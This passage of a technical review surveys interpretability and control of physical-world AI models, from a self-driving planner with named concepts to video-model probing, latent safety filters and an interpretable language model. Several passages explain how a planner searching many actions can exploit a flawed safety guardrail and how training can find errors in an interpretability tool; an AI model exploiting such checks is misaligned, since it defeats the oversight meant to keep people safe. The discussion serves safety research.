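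One way to make swapped activations indistinguishable from ordinary ones is to pass only speed and friction from the earlier layers to the later ones, each as a single number with a consistent meaning. Swapping in a speed of 20 m/s then produces the same activity in the later layers as a real car at 20 m/s on the same road. Mao and Ruchkin's named state is a bottleneck of this kind. The drawback is that the network can't use anything the designer left out.

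Fixing the mapping also does not make the causal model true. Esponera and Cinà warn that the method will teach a network a mistaken causal model as readily as a correct one. For example, the stopping-distance formula leaves out the driver's reaction time. If the driver takes one second to brake, a car at 20 m/s travels another 20 metres first, so the total on the road with $\mu = 0.5$ is 60 metres rather than 40. If the network were trained on real stops, its task loss would conflict with its swap loss, which might alert the designer to the mistake. If the training data came from the same formula, there would be no conflict, and the network could have perfect swap accuracy while underestimating the distance by a third. Finding the error would then require measuring the stopping distance of a real car.

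## A self-driving planner with a layer of named concepts

Stopping distance has a textbook formula, but much of driving doesn't. Engineers can still name the situations drivers respond to, such as a cyclist nearby, even when they can't write an equation for them. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, built a planner that chooses its path using a layer of named situations, and tested it in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the system, called a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

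### Concept bottleneck models

CW-Net is based on the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first scores the input on several concepts that people have chosen in advance, then computes its answer from those scores alone. Given an X-ray of a knee, it might score bone spurs and other signs of damage, then use those scores to estimate how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who thinks a bone spur isn't there can set its score to zero and see how the estimate changes.

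Designers can train both stages together with the loss

$$L = \ell_{\text{task}}\big(f(\hat c),\,y\big) + \lambda\sum_j \ell_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_j,\,c_j),$$

where $\hat c_j$ is the model's score for concept $j$, $c_j$ is the correct label, $f$ is the second stage and $y$ is the right answer. Mao and Ruchkin's model has a similar layout, with physical quantities such as an angle in place of the concepts.

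*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) counts concept-based models as interpretable by design because the concepts are part of the learning. Post-hoc methods instead work only if a finished network's latent state contains the concepts in a usable form. In *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues had already used concept bottlenecks to predict a car's control commands.

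### Where the concepts enter the planner

Motional's original planner chooses a path in four steps:

1. The car's perception software turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, including the road users, the map and the route.
2. A network proposes a set of possible paths.
3. An encoder combines the scene with each path $i$ to produce a list of numbers, $z_i$.
4. A final "reward" layer scores each path by how closely it resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the path with the highest score.

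The planner learned these scores from 80 hours of expert driving. To make CW-Net, the researchers removed the reward layer and put two new layers in its place:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i).$$

The concept classifier $C$ gives a value to each named situation. The three that mattered in the road tests were "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new reward layer $R'$ scores the path using only the values from $C$.

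Kenny and colleagues trained $C$ to match labels for the type of situation and $R'$ to choose the same path as the original planner. They froze everything before these two layers. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data for the concepts contained 130 million labelled examples.

A classifier trained on a frozen network is a probe, and the network may not use the information that the probe detects. CW-Net avoids this problem by passing the planner's decision through the concepts, so the planner can't score a path without the classifier's output.

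CW-Net falls between trained-in and post-hoc interpretability because its last two layers have a built-in meaning, but most of the network was trained to drive before anyone added the concepts. The classifier can only find information that the frozen encoder already provides. The concepts also don't affect which paths the planner considers. If the network never proposes a path around a parked van, changing the concept values won't produce one.

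### Three unexpected stops

The researchers tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. A screen showed the planned path and the concept values as percentages.

In one place, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the screen suggested that the car was stopping because it was close to another vehicle. When the driver moved it further from the parked cars, the value for that concept fell and the car set off. This supports the second explanation, although the move may have changed other things, such as the car's position relative to the area. The test used a variant in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and so only described its decision.

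Elsewhere, the car braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, even though there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, and its speed and concept values followed a very similar pattern.

This rules out the cone as the cause, but it doesn't prove that this concept was responsible. A more direct test would set the concept's value to zero inside the network and check whether the planner then chose to drive on. CW-Net's design makes that easy, but the road test changed only the scene.

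The third case matters most for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis found that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate, rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

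The low value alone didn't prove this, because the classifier might have been bad at recognising cyclists. An engineer could also have found the fault by checking the planner's inputs. But the display gave the driver a reason to be careful before anyone had checked, when the car still seemed to be driving safely.

### Whether other people predicted the car better

These cases involved very few people, so Kenny and colleagues recreated them in an online study with 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanation of each stop and a control group saw a generic one. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Average agreement was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but the study tested whether people abandon a wrong explanation after seeing a better one, not whether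 they can predict what the car will do next.

The version in *Nature* tested more directly whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed results from 99 people and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions, including predictions of surprising events in the larger study.

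The larger study used recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car. Participants watching a recording don't have to take over in time to prevent a collision. The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes, and that safety drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, which could be a serious drawback in an emergency.

### The cost in driving performance

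In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, adding the concept layer changed every measure of driving performance by less than 1 per cent. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes this as a comparison with top driving algorithms, but in the 2024 paper the figure compares CW-Net with the same planner before the layer was added.

The small loss in performance is encouraging, but it may not apply to other planners. This planner was an early experimental version with known weaknesses, and the researchers trained the new reward layer to copy its choices. The loss might be larger for a stronger planner, or for a network that had to learn to drive using the concepts from the start.

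The concept values were much less reliable than the driving. On new data, the classifier's average accuracy was 54 per cent. It detected 77 per cent of the cases where a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, it was right only 23 per cent of the time. False alarms like the non-existent stopped vehicle should therefore be common.

It seems odd that a planner could drive as well as before while relying on concepts that are so often wrong. Perhaps the final choice among paths matters little in most scenes, because the frozen network already proposes sensible ones. Or perhaps the concept values contain useful information that their names don't describe.

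### Leakage

Researchers call this second possibility leakage. Engineers Ireland's *Artificial intelligence researchers focus on improving models ability to explain predictions* describes it as a known problem with concept bottleneck models, which can use unwanted information even when people define the concepts in advance.

For example, suppose that a planner has one concept, "approaching stopped vehicle", with a value $\hat c$ between 0 and 1. The final layer starts braking $100\hat c - 50$ metres before the vehicle, and a negative result means that it doesn't brake. (The numbers are invented.)

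| Scene | Concept value | Braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| No vehicle, dry road | 0.1 | Never |
| No vehicle, wet road | 0.2 | Never |
| Stopped vehicle, dry road | 0.8 | 30 metres away |
| Stopped vehicle, wet road | 0.9 | 40 metres away |

If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is right every time. But its value also depends on whether the road is wet, and the final layer uses this to brake earlier. A driver who saw 80 per cent on one road and 90 per cent on another would probably assume the planner was a little more certain the second time. Leakage also makes the concept harder to control. If an operator set the value to 1, meaning there is definitely a vehicle, the car would brake from 50 metres away on both roads.

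One way to measure leakage is to calculate how much the concept value reveals about the decision $y$ to someone who already knows the true answer $c$:

$$I(\hat c;\,y \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c,\,c).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If there is a stopped vehicle, two braking distances are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty, which the concept value removes. If there is no vehicle, the car never brakes, so there is no uncertainty to remove. When all four scenes are equally common, the leakage averages half a bit.

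A score above zero doesn't always indicate a fault, because the measure also reflects legitimate uncertainty. A vehicle half hidden by fog should have a lower value than one in plain view, and a planner may have good reason to treat the two differently.

The simplest remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before the final layer uses it. In the example, the car would then brake at the same distance on wet and dry roads, which is worse driving, so the designer would have to add "wet road" as a separate concept. Another remedy is to train the final layer on the true labels, so it never learns to use the extra information. This only partly works, because the layer still receives values such as 0.8 and 0.9 when the car is driving and may respond to them differently.

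A designer can also choose concepts that better match what the network has already learned. Engineers Ireland describes an MIT method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method selects the most relevant features and turns them into a handful of concepts. A language model that can also process images then describes each concept in words. Choosing concepts this way could reduce the need for extra information in the concept values, but the descriptions could still be incomplete or wrong.

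CW-Net's design makes some leakage likely. A label such as "close to cyclist" describes the scene, which is the same for every path the planner considers. If the concept values depended only on the scene, every path would get the same score and the planner couldn't choose between them. So the values must also depend on the path, which the label doesn't describe.

Some of this dependence is consistent with the concepts' names, since one path may pass closer to a cyclist than another. But Kenny and colleagues trained the two new layers jointly, which usually means that training also adjusts the concept classifier to reduce errors in the final choice. Training would then favour any information about the path that helped reproduce the original planner's choice, even if it was unrelated to the concept's name.

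This leaves two explanations for the stop beside the traffic cone, and the screen would look the same under either. The planner may have mistaken something for a stopped vehicle, as the researchers believe. Or the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" may partly have come to indicate that the original planner would brake there.

Kenny and colleagues report no test for leakage in the 2024 paper. One test would be to round the concept values, retrain the reward layer and repeat the nuPlan simulations. If the car drove much worse, the planner had probably been relying on more than the named concepts.

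## Large video and robot models interpreted after training

Developers train the largest models for the physical world on huge collections of video or robot recordings, without a layer of named concepts or a built-in equation of motion. Researchers therefore have to interpret these models after training. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to label positions or decide in advance which variables matter, so a model can learn from ordinary video of things that no textbook law covers well, such as crowds and spilled drinks. Another is that researchers can investigate new questions about a model long after its training. If they could find and set the physical quantities inside it, developers would have much less reason to build those quantities in.

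### Speed and direction in a video model

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for such quantities in two video models, Meta's V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both learn from videos with parts hidden. V-JEPA 2 predicts the latent state of the hidden parts, while VideoMAE-v2 predicts their pixels. The researchers froze each model's encoder and ran it on videos with known properties. At every layer, they averaged the activity over all positions and moments, then fitted a linear probe to the average.

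One set of videos came in matched pairs, one physically possible and the other not. In an impossible video, an object might vanish or a cube turn into a cone. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, probes distinguished the two with about 50 per cent accuracy, which is close to chance. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. This happened at the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model.

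The other main set contained 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but the direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through. There, many of the network's units respond most strongly to one direction of motion and less to others, roughly following

$$y = b + g\cos(\theta - \theta_0),$$

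where $y$ is the unit's activity, $\theta$ is the ball's direction, $\theta_0$ is the direction that the unit responds to most, and $b$ and $g$ are constants. The values of $\theta_0$ cover the whole circle. A circular code makes sense for an angle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but very different numbers.

### How many numbers must change together

In principle, two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, are enough to store a direction. To find out how many V-JEPA 2 uses, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe for direction, removed the part of the activity that the probe had used, and repeated this on what was left until the probes failed. They estimate that direction occupies 40 to 50 independent features where it first becomes readable, and up to 80 near the output.

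They then tried to change the direction. They altered the activity for 103 test videos so that the probes would read 90 degrees, and checked the result with a separate probe not used to make the change. Before the change, that probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Using one to five of the original probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while using 20 reduced it to 11.9. In language models, by contrast, researchers can often change a behaviour such as refusal by moving the activity along a single direction.

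This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a compact set of state variables in a large video model. The numbers that encode direction also overlap with those that distinguish possible from impossible videos no more than one would expect of random groups of the same size. A physics simulator, by contrast, would store the direction once and use it for everything. The two abilities do rely on some of the same computation, though. Blocking attention between nearby positions and moments in the layers where direction emerges reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos from 78 to 62 per cent, but hardly changed accuracy at classifying still images.

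The code may be simpler than the count of 40 to 50 features suggests. Suppose a network stored 50 noisy copies of a room's temperature. Removing or changing one copy would barely affect a probe that read all of them. But the temperature would still be a single quantity, and an operator could set it with a formula that changed all 50 copies together. Joseph and colleagues also judged success by a probe's reading. They did not test whether V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball rolling in the new direction, which would make the variable controllable.

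They also mention a model trained on simulations of physical equations instead of video, in which changing a few dimensions is enough to alter a physical phenomenon. They conclude that whether a model has compact variables depends on its training data and objective. That is a reason to intervene during training, but whether the designer has to name the variables remains an open question.

### A steering test that could hardly fail

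*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports much easier control over a smaller version of VideoMAE. Alam trained a probe on the fifth layer to tell possible videos from impossible ones, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activity made the probe classify all 72 test videos as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible.

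This follows from arithmetic. If the probe's score is $w\cdot h$ for activity $h$, and $v$ is the vector $w$ rescaled to length 1, then

$$w\cdot(h + \alpha v) = w\cdot h + \alpha\|w\|.$$

A large enough $\alpha$ will push the score past any threshold, whether or not the network uses that direction. Alam also found that the same change had no effect when made in later layers, and took this as evidence that the model's physics is located in the fifth layer and earlier. But the probe reads the fifth layer, which the network computes before the later ones, so changing those could not have affected the reading. Changes in earlier layers did carry forward to the fifth. The experiment doesn't show that steering changes the model's predictions about the world.

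### Steering a robot arm with words

Robot models are a better test because their output is movement. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot. Developers usually make one by retraining a language model that can also process images, so it still has a vocabulary that researchers can use to label its internal activity.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this vocabulary to choose what to change. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

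$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where the input $x$ determines the weights $f_i$. Comparing a vector $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary gives a list of the words it promotes. The researchers picked groups of vectors whose words had to do with "fast", "slow", "up" and so on, and fixed their weights at a chosen value $\alpha$ while the robot model ran. This needed no further training.

In simulation, they steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten household tasks. The "fast" groups made the arm move 28 per cent further on average than the "slow" groups. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on the number of vectors and the value of $\alpha$. These results measure how far the arm moved, not how often it completed the task.

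They also steered π0-FAST, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a real UR5 robot arm. They first retrained it on recordings in which a person had varied the height or speed of the movement without labelling it. Over ten runs, the "low" group produced the lowest paths when the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, while the "high" group made little difference. In a second task, "slow" reduced the speed and "fast" made little difference. The "low" and "slow" interventions both had a stronger effect than adding the same word to the robot's instruction.

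The speed test showed that "slow" led the model to propose smaller movements, but not that the arm could finish the task with those smaller movements. To compare all the versions from the same positions, the researchers let the robot carry out only the unsteered commands and recorded what each steered version would have done next.

Although a robot model may respond to "slow", an operator can't use this method to set an exact speed, such as 20 centimetres per second. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They also found that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks, so someone would have to repeat the checks after each round of retraining.

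Post-hoc methods may be more useful for finding faults. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) places the problem at the later stage where the models generate actions, because probes could read the link between an instruction and the scene with over 99 per cent accuracy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies similar methods to two newer robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to find where changes in wording affect the action. Knowing which part of a robot model has failed helps an engineer repair the model, even if nobody can set its variables.

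### Setting the state of a predictor

The most careful test of control after training compares an edited network with an edited simulator. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained small transformers to predict what comes next in two kinds of simulation. One was Othello, the board game that Vafa and colleagues also used. The other was Rayworld, in which two discs move at constant speed on a flat surface. The network receives as input only a row of pixels showing the view across the surface from one edge.

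After training, the researchers moved one disc in the simulator and tried to make the same change inside the network. If the edit worked, the network's next prediction should match the next frame from the edited simulator. They tried three methods:

- Change the latent state by the smallest amount that makes a linear probe read the new position.
- Adjust the latent state in many small steps until a more complex probe reads the new position.
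- Train a separate network to convert the simulator's state directly into a latent state, and overwrite the latent state at one layer with the result. They call this an inverse map.

They scored the edits with

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}},$$

where $d_{\text{old}}$ is the distance between the network's prediction and the unedited simulator's next output, and $d_{\text{new}}$ is the distance to the edited one's. They measured both distances only where the two outputs differ. A score of 1 is a perfect edit, and −1 means that the edit had no effect.

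| Simulation | Linear probe's score (1 is perfect) | Linear edit | Stepwise edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Othello without flipping pieces | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 pixels | 0.89 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.71 |

In ordinary Othello, every method worked. In the version without flipping, a probe could read the board perfectly, but no edit succeeded. Each piece's colour in that version follows from its square, so the network never needs to store colours separately. In Rayworld, both probe-based methods failed, while the inverse map succeeded. The inverse map scored 0.59, which means the prediction was roughly four times closer to the edited world than to the original.

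The inverse map is the strongest result in favour of interpreting models after training, because it let researchers control the predictor without changing how it learned. But it works by writing a rough version of the next frame into the network, not by setting a stored position. It also needed about 1.2 million latent states, each paired with the simulator's true state, and nobody has such pairs for ordinary video. Eight numbers describe everything that moves in Rayworld, but in a real kitchen, overwriting the latent state from a short list of positions could erase whatever the list left out. The edit also affects only the next prediction, unless someone rewrites the network's record of earlier frames too.

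Brodjian and colleagues then trained the network to fix its latent state before receiving the viewpoint from which it would have to draw the next frame. With a fixed viewpoint, a network can predict well by shifting the previous picture along, but to draw the scene from any viewpoint it has to encode where the discs are. In the 8-pixel version, the linear edit's score rose from 0.21 to 0.55 and the stepwise edit's from −0.07 to 0.42. The improvement was smaller with 128 pixels. The better prediction task made the discs' positions easier to control, even though the researchers hadn't given the network any positions to learn from.

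### The scale objection

Many AI researchers would expect all this hand-designed structure to become obsolete. The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In chess, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. On this view, a designer who writes a car's equations into a network is repeating the mistake.

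Some of the evidence on physical-world models supports training large models first and interpreting them afterward. Joseph and colleagues found no reliable point at which smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 began to separate possible from impossible videos, but they did find one in the largest version. The final version of their paper, published in July 2026, describes its scattered representations as "sufficient for making physical predictions". Built-in structure has so far brought only modest gains to large models, as with the learned energy function that Chen, Zhan and colleagues added to three video models. It also leaves things out. For example, the driving equations in Mao and Ruchkin's model don't represent pedestrians, although thousands would appear in a large enough training set of street videos.

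This objection is probably right about prediction in ordinary conditions, but it is less convincing for conditions unlike the training data. Brodjian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kang and colleagues in which video generators predicted motion accurately in familiar conditions but poorly in unfamiliar ones. Häon and colleagues had to retrain π0-FAST before it worked reasonably well with their robot arm, because its training data had not included that set-up. More varied data may fix some of these failures, so they are evidence about current models, not about a permanent limit.

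Training also doesn't push a larger model to store information that its prediction task doesn't require. The networks in Rayworld had already closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between a trivial guess and the best achievable prediction. Brodjian and colleagues argue that making such a network bigger would therefore not push it any further towards representing the discs' positions as a simulator does. More data would help if it came from interventions, such as a fleet of robots pushing and lifting millions of objects. But the proposal to build interpretability into training already includes collecting such data, so the two approaches don't differ on this point.

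The other difficulty is safety. Someone approving a robot for use near people needs evidence about rare accidents, and a high average success rate provides little. Supporters of large models with unnamed variables propose training a safety check on examples of failure.

### Preventing a spill without naming the variables

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) developed such a check, called a latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. One of their tasks was to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. It would be very hard to write equations for a soft bag of loose sweets, or to list the variables that determine whether it will spill, but a person can easily see whether it has spilled.

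The filter needs a world model with a latent state $z$ and a function $f$ that predicts the next one. People label recorded pictures as safe or failed, and a small network learns a score $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures. A second network then learns a value $V$ that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value is negative if a failure has already happened or if every possible action $a$ leads to one. Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so $\ell(z)$ might be 1. But if even the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.5, then $V(z)$ is −0.5 too. Before each movement, the filter predicts the next latent state and calculates its value. If the value is too low, a separate safety controller takes over.

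The filter learned to detect danger early. In a simulation where a robot had to lift a block from between two others, one failed attempt ended at step 28, after the outer blocks had fallen. The filter's value became negative at step 14, as they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent.

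On the real arm, the researchers tested the filter with a controller trained to pick up the bag badly. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were only one Skittle each. The filter also left a good controller's performance unchanged. Nobody could have described this kind of failure with a formula, so these results are the best evidence here that useful control doesn't always require named variables.

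The method still needs labelled failures. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings of the arm, including 150 in which a person spilled the sweets on purpose, and the researchers labelled the failures by hand. Spilling sweets does little harm, but nobody would collect 150 recordings of a robot injuring someone. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict. They also accept that it has no formal guarantee, because there can be errors in the world model, the failure labels or the learned value.

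They also tested it on bags it had not seen. It worked with Skittles in green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, but failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, while the part of the model that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves. With a named variable for stiffness, an engineer could at least have checked whether the new bag's stiffness was within the range of the training data.

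Later filters address some of these limits. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator specify a new kind of failure with a picture while the robot is running. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the next observation, and makes the filter more cautious when they disagree. That comparison can reveal a wrong prediction, but not an object missing from both latent states.

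### An obstacle missing from the latent state

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a planner that steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. The planner uses a world model that receives camera pictures and the ball's position and speed. A block placed at a random spot in the maze is plainly visible in the pictures, but the world model learned to predict its own next latent state without needing to record where the block was.

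They built 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. They then compared three filters, each adjusted to accept about 2 per cent of all unsafe actions:

| Latent state that the filter uses | Pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, when the block is the danger | Goals reached |
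|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37 per cent of all runs and the block in 11 per cent. The separate encoder reduced these collision rates to 6 and 1 per cent.

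The first row is a serious problem for the plan to train first and interpret later. The latent states for the two scenes in a pair were almost identical, so no probe or steering method could have found the block in them. An engineer who knew only that the filter accepted 2 per cent of unsafe actions would have had no warning that it could not detect one kind of danger.

The other rows complicate the case for trained-in interpretability. Adding a safety term to the world model's loss barely helped, although Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for that term and one training run. The separate encoder worked well, but of its 20 numbers, only those for the ball's position and speed have names. The results depended on whether training pushed some part of the system to keep track of the block. The experiment used one maze and one world model, so other models may lose less.

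### Planning against explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system can be controllable because of how it chooses its actions. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His company, AMI Labs, is now trying to build them. LeCun (2026) contrasts systems that go straight from a situation to an action with AMI Labs' approach, in which a world model predicts the consequences of possible actions and a planner searches for those that accomplish a task. The company's website, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, says that its world models learn abstract representations of sensor data. A longer version, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs Real World Real Intelligence*, adds that the planning is "subject to safety guardrails" and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare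 among the intended uses.

One simple way to write such a planner is

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(z_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(z_t)\le 0 \text{ for every } t,$$

where $C$ measures how far the predicted latent state $z_t$ is from completing the task, and $g$ is positive when a state breaks a safety rule. An operator can give the machine a new task by changing $C$, without retraining the world model. That is a real form of control, and most robot models that produce actions directly don't have it.

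Not every variable has to be readable. The planner that Thorpe and colleagues tested needed only a picture of the goal, and $C$ was the distance between latent states. But for a guardrail such as "keep the pressure below 10 bar", $g$ needs an estimate of the pressure in bar. For "don't spill", a score learned from labelled pictures may be enough, as it was for the Skittles. In both cases, the latent state has to contain the relevant information, and someone has to build a reliable way to read it.

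The maze experiment shows how a guardrail can fail. LeCun co-authored the world model that Mootz and colleagues adapted for it. A planner using that model could have satisfied its guardrail and still hit the block, because no function $g$ of the latent state could have depended on the block's position. AMI Labs' own models may not have this fault, but writing down the objective would not rule it out.

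A guardrail may also fail more often when a planner searches for actions than in ordinary use. If $g$ wrongly approves one dangerous action in a thousand, random actions will rarely trigger the mistake, but a planner that compares thousands of possibilities may find it often, especially if the dangerous action is also the quickest way to finish the task. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and they leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to the actions a planner proposes.

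## Language models trained to be interpretable, and the objection to optimising against the interpreter

Training searches over a network's weights and can find errors in an interpretability tool, much as a planner can find errors in a safety check. Researchers have mostly discussed this danger for language models, some of which are now built to be interpretable from the start.

### A language model with a layer of concepts

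Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Like Motional's planner, it has a layer of named concepts, but it has far more of them and an extra channel for whatever they miss. Just before choosing a word, the model splits its latent state into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

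- $\hat k$ combines 33,732 named concepts. Each has a learned vector $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1.
- $\hat u$ does the same for 101,196 further concepts, whose meanings nobody chooses in advance.
- $\varepsilon$, the residual, is whatever remains of $h$.

The last layer is linear, so the score for a word with output vector $W_y$ is also a sum of three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat k\cdot W_y + \hat u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

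Suppose the concept "tenancy law" has a strength of 0.8 and $K_i\cdot W_y$ is 2.5 for the word "landlord". The concept then adds $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$ to that word's score, so removing it from the sum lowers the score by exactly 2.

The parts would add up to exactly $h$ even if the concept vectors were random, because the residual is whatever is left over. The training losses have to give the concept vectors meaning. One loss matches the strengths to concept labels on each passage of text. Another trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and a third penalises overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly switches off parts of the residual, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

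No textbook lists the concepts in ordinary writing, so Madsen and colleagues had to build a library of them. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped these into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters and helped merge near-duplicates. The researchers trained a smaller network to label passages with the resulting concepts and ran it on the whole training corpus.

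The meaning of each concept therefore depends on the judgement of other models. To check the names, the researchers gave lists of words associated with each concept to people, who recognised a concept in 55 per cent of their responses. In a second test of 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the machine-written names at an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for a similar but wrong concept. The labels on individual passages are less convincing. A language model rated their relevance on new text at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

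### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful explanation, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention on the model. Validity requires the intervention to be of a kind included in the model's training, because otherwise the result may only reflect how the model responds to something unfamiliar.

One way to test whether a word in the prompt matters is to replace it with a blank. An ordinary language model has never learned what a blank means, but Steerling learned by filling in blanks, so they are a familiar input.

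The first version of the model did not meet the validity condition for changes to its concepts. To steer it towards a concept, the researchers added the concept's vector to the activity in several earlier layers, where the exact formula for the last layer doesn't apply. A language model then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, averaged over 72 concepts:

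| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Final base version, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering damaged the text, and about a third of concepts did not become active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues say this happened because the model was never trained with injected concepts. They therefore added short training phases that injected concepts and rewarded the right response. In a smaller controlled comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and barely affected other abilities. Even so, steering the final version worked only about as well as naming the concept in the first version's prompt.

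The same lesson probably applies to robots. If an operator will need to set a variable inside a robot's network, training should include examples in which someone sets it, as interchange intervention training does.

### The cost in capability

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, using a roughly thousandfold range of computing power $C$. They fitted the lowest achievable loss with

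$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha},$$

where a more negative $\alpha$ means faster improvement. Adding concepts changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 in conventional models, which write one word after another, and from −0.053 to −0.072 in models of Steerling's kind. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed offset. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the concept models caught up, with their loss falling by a further 7 and 12 per cent relative to the ordinary models over the whole range.

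Some of that catching up is probably an artefact, because the smallest concept models started at a disadvantage. The concept layer makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling. The results are good evidence that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. They don't establish how large it is at 8 billion parameters, because the comparison at that size is with other developers' models instead of an otherwise identical model without concepts.

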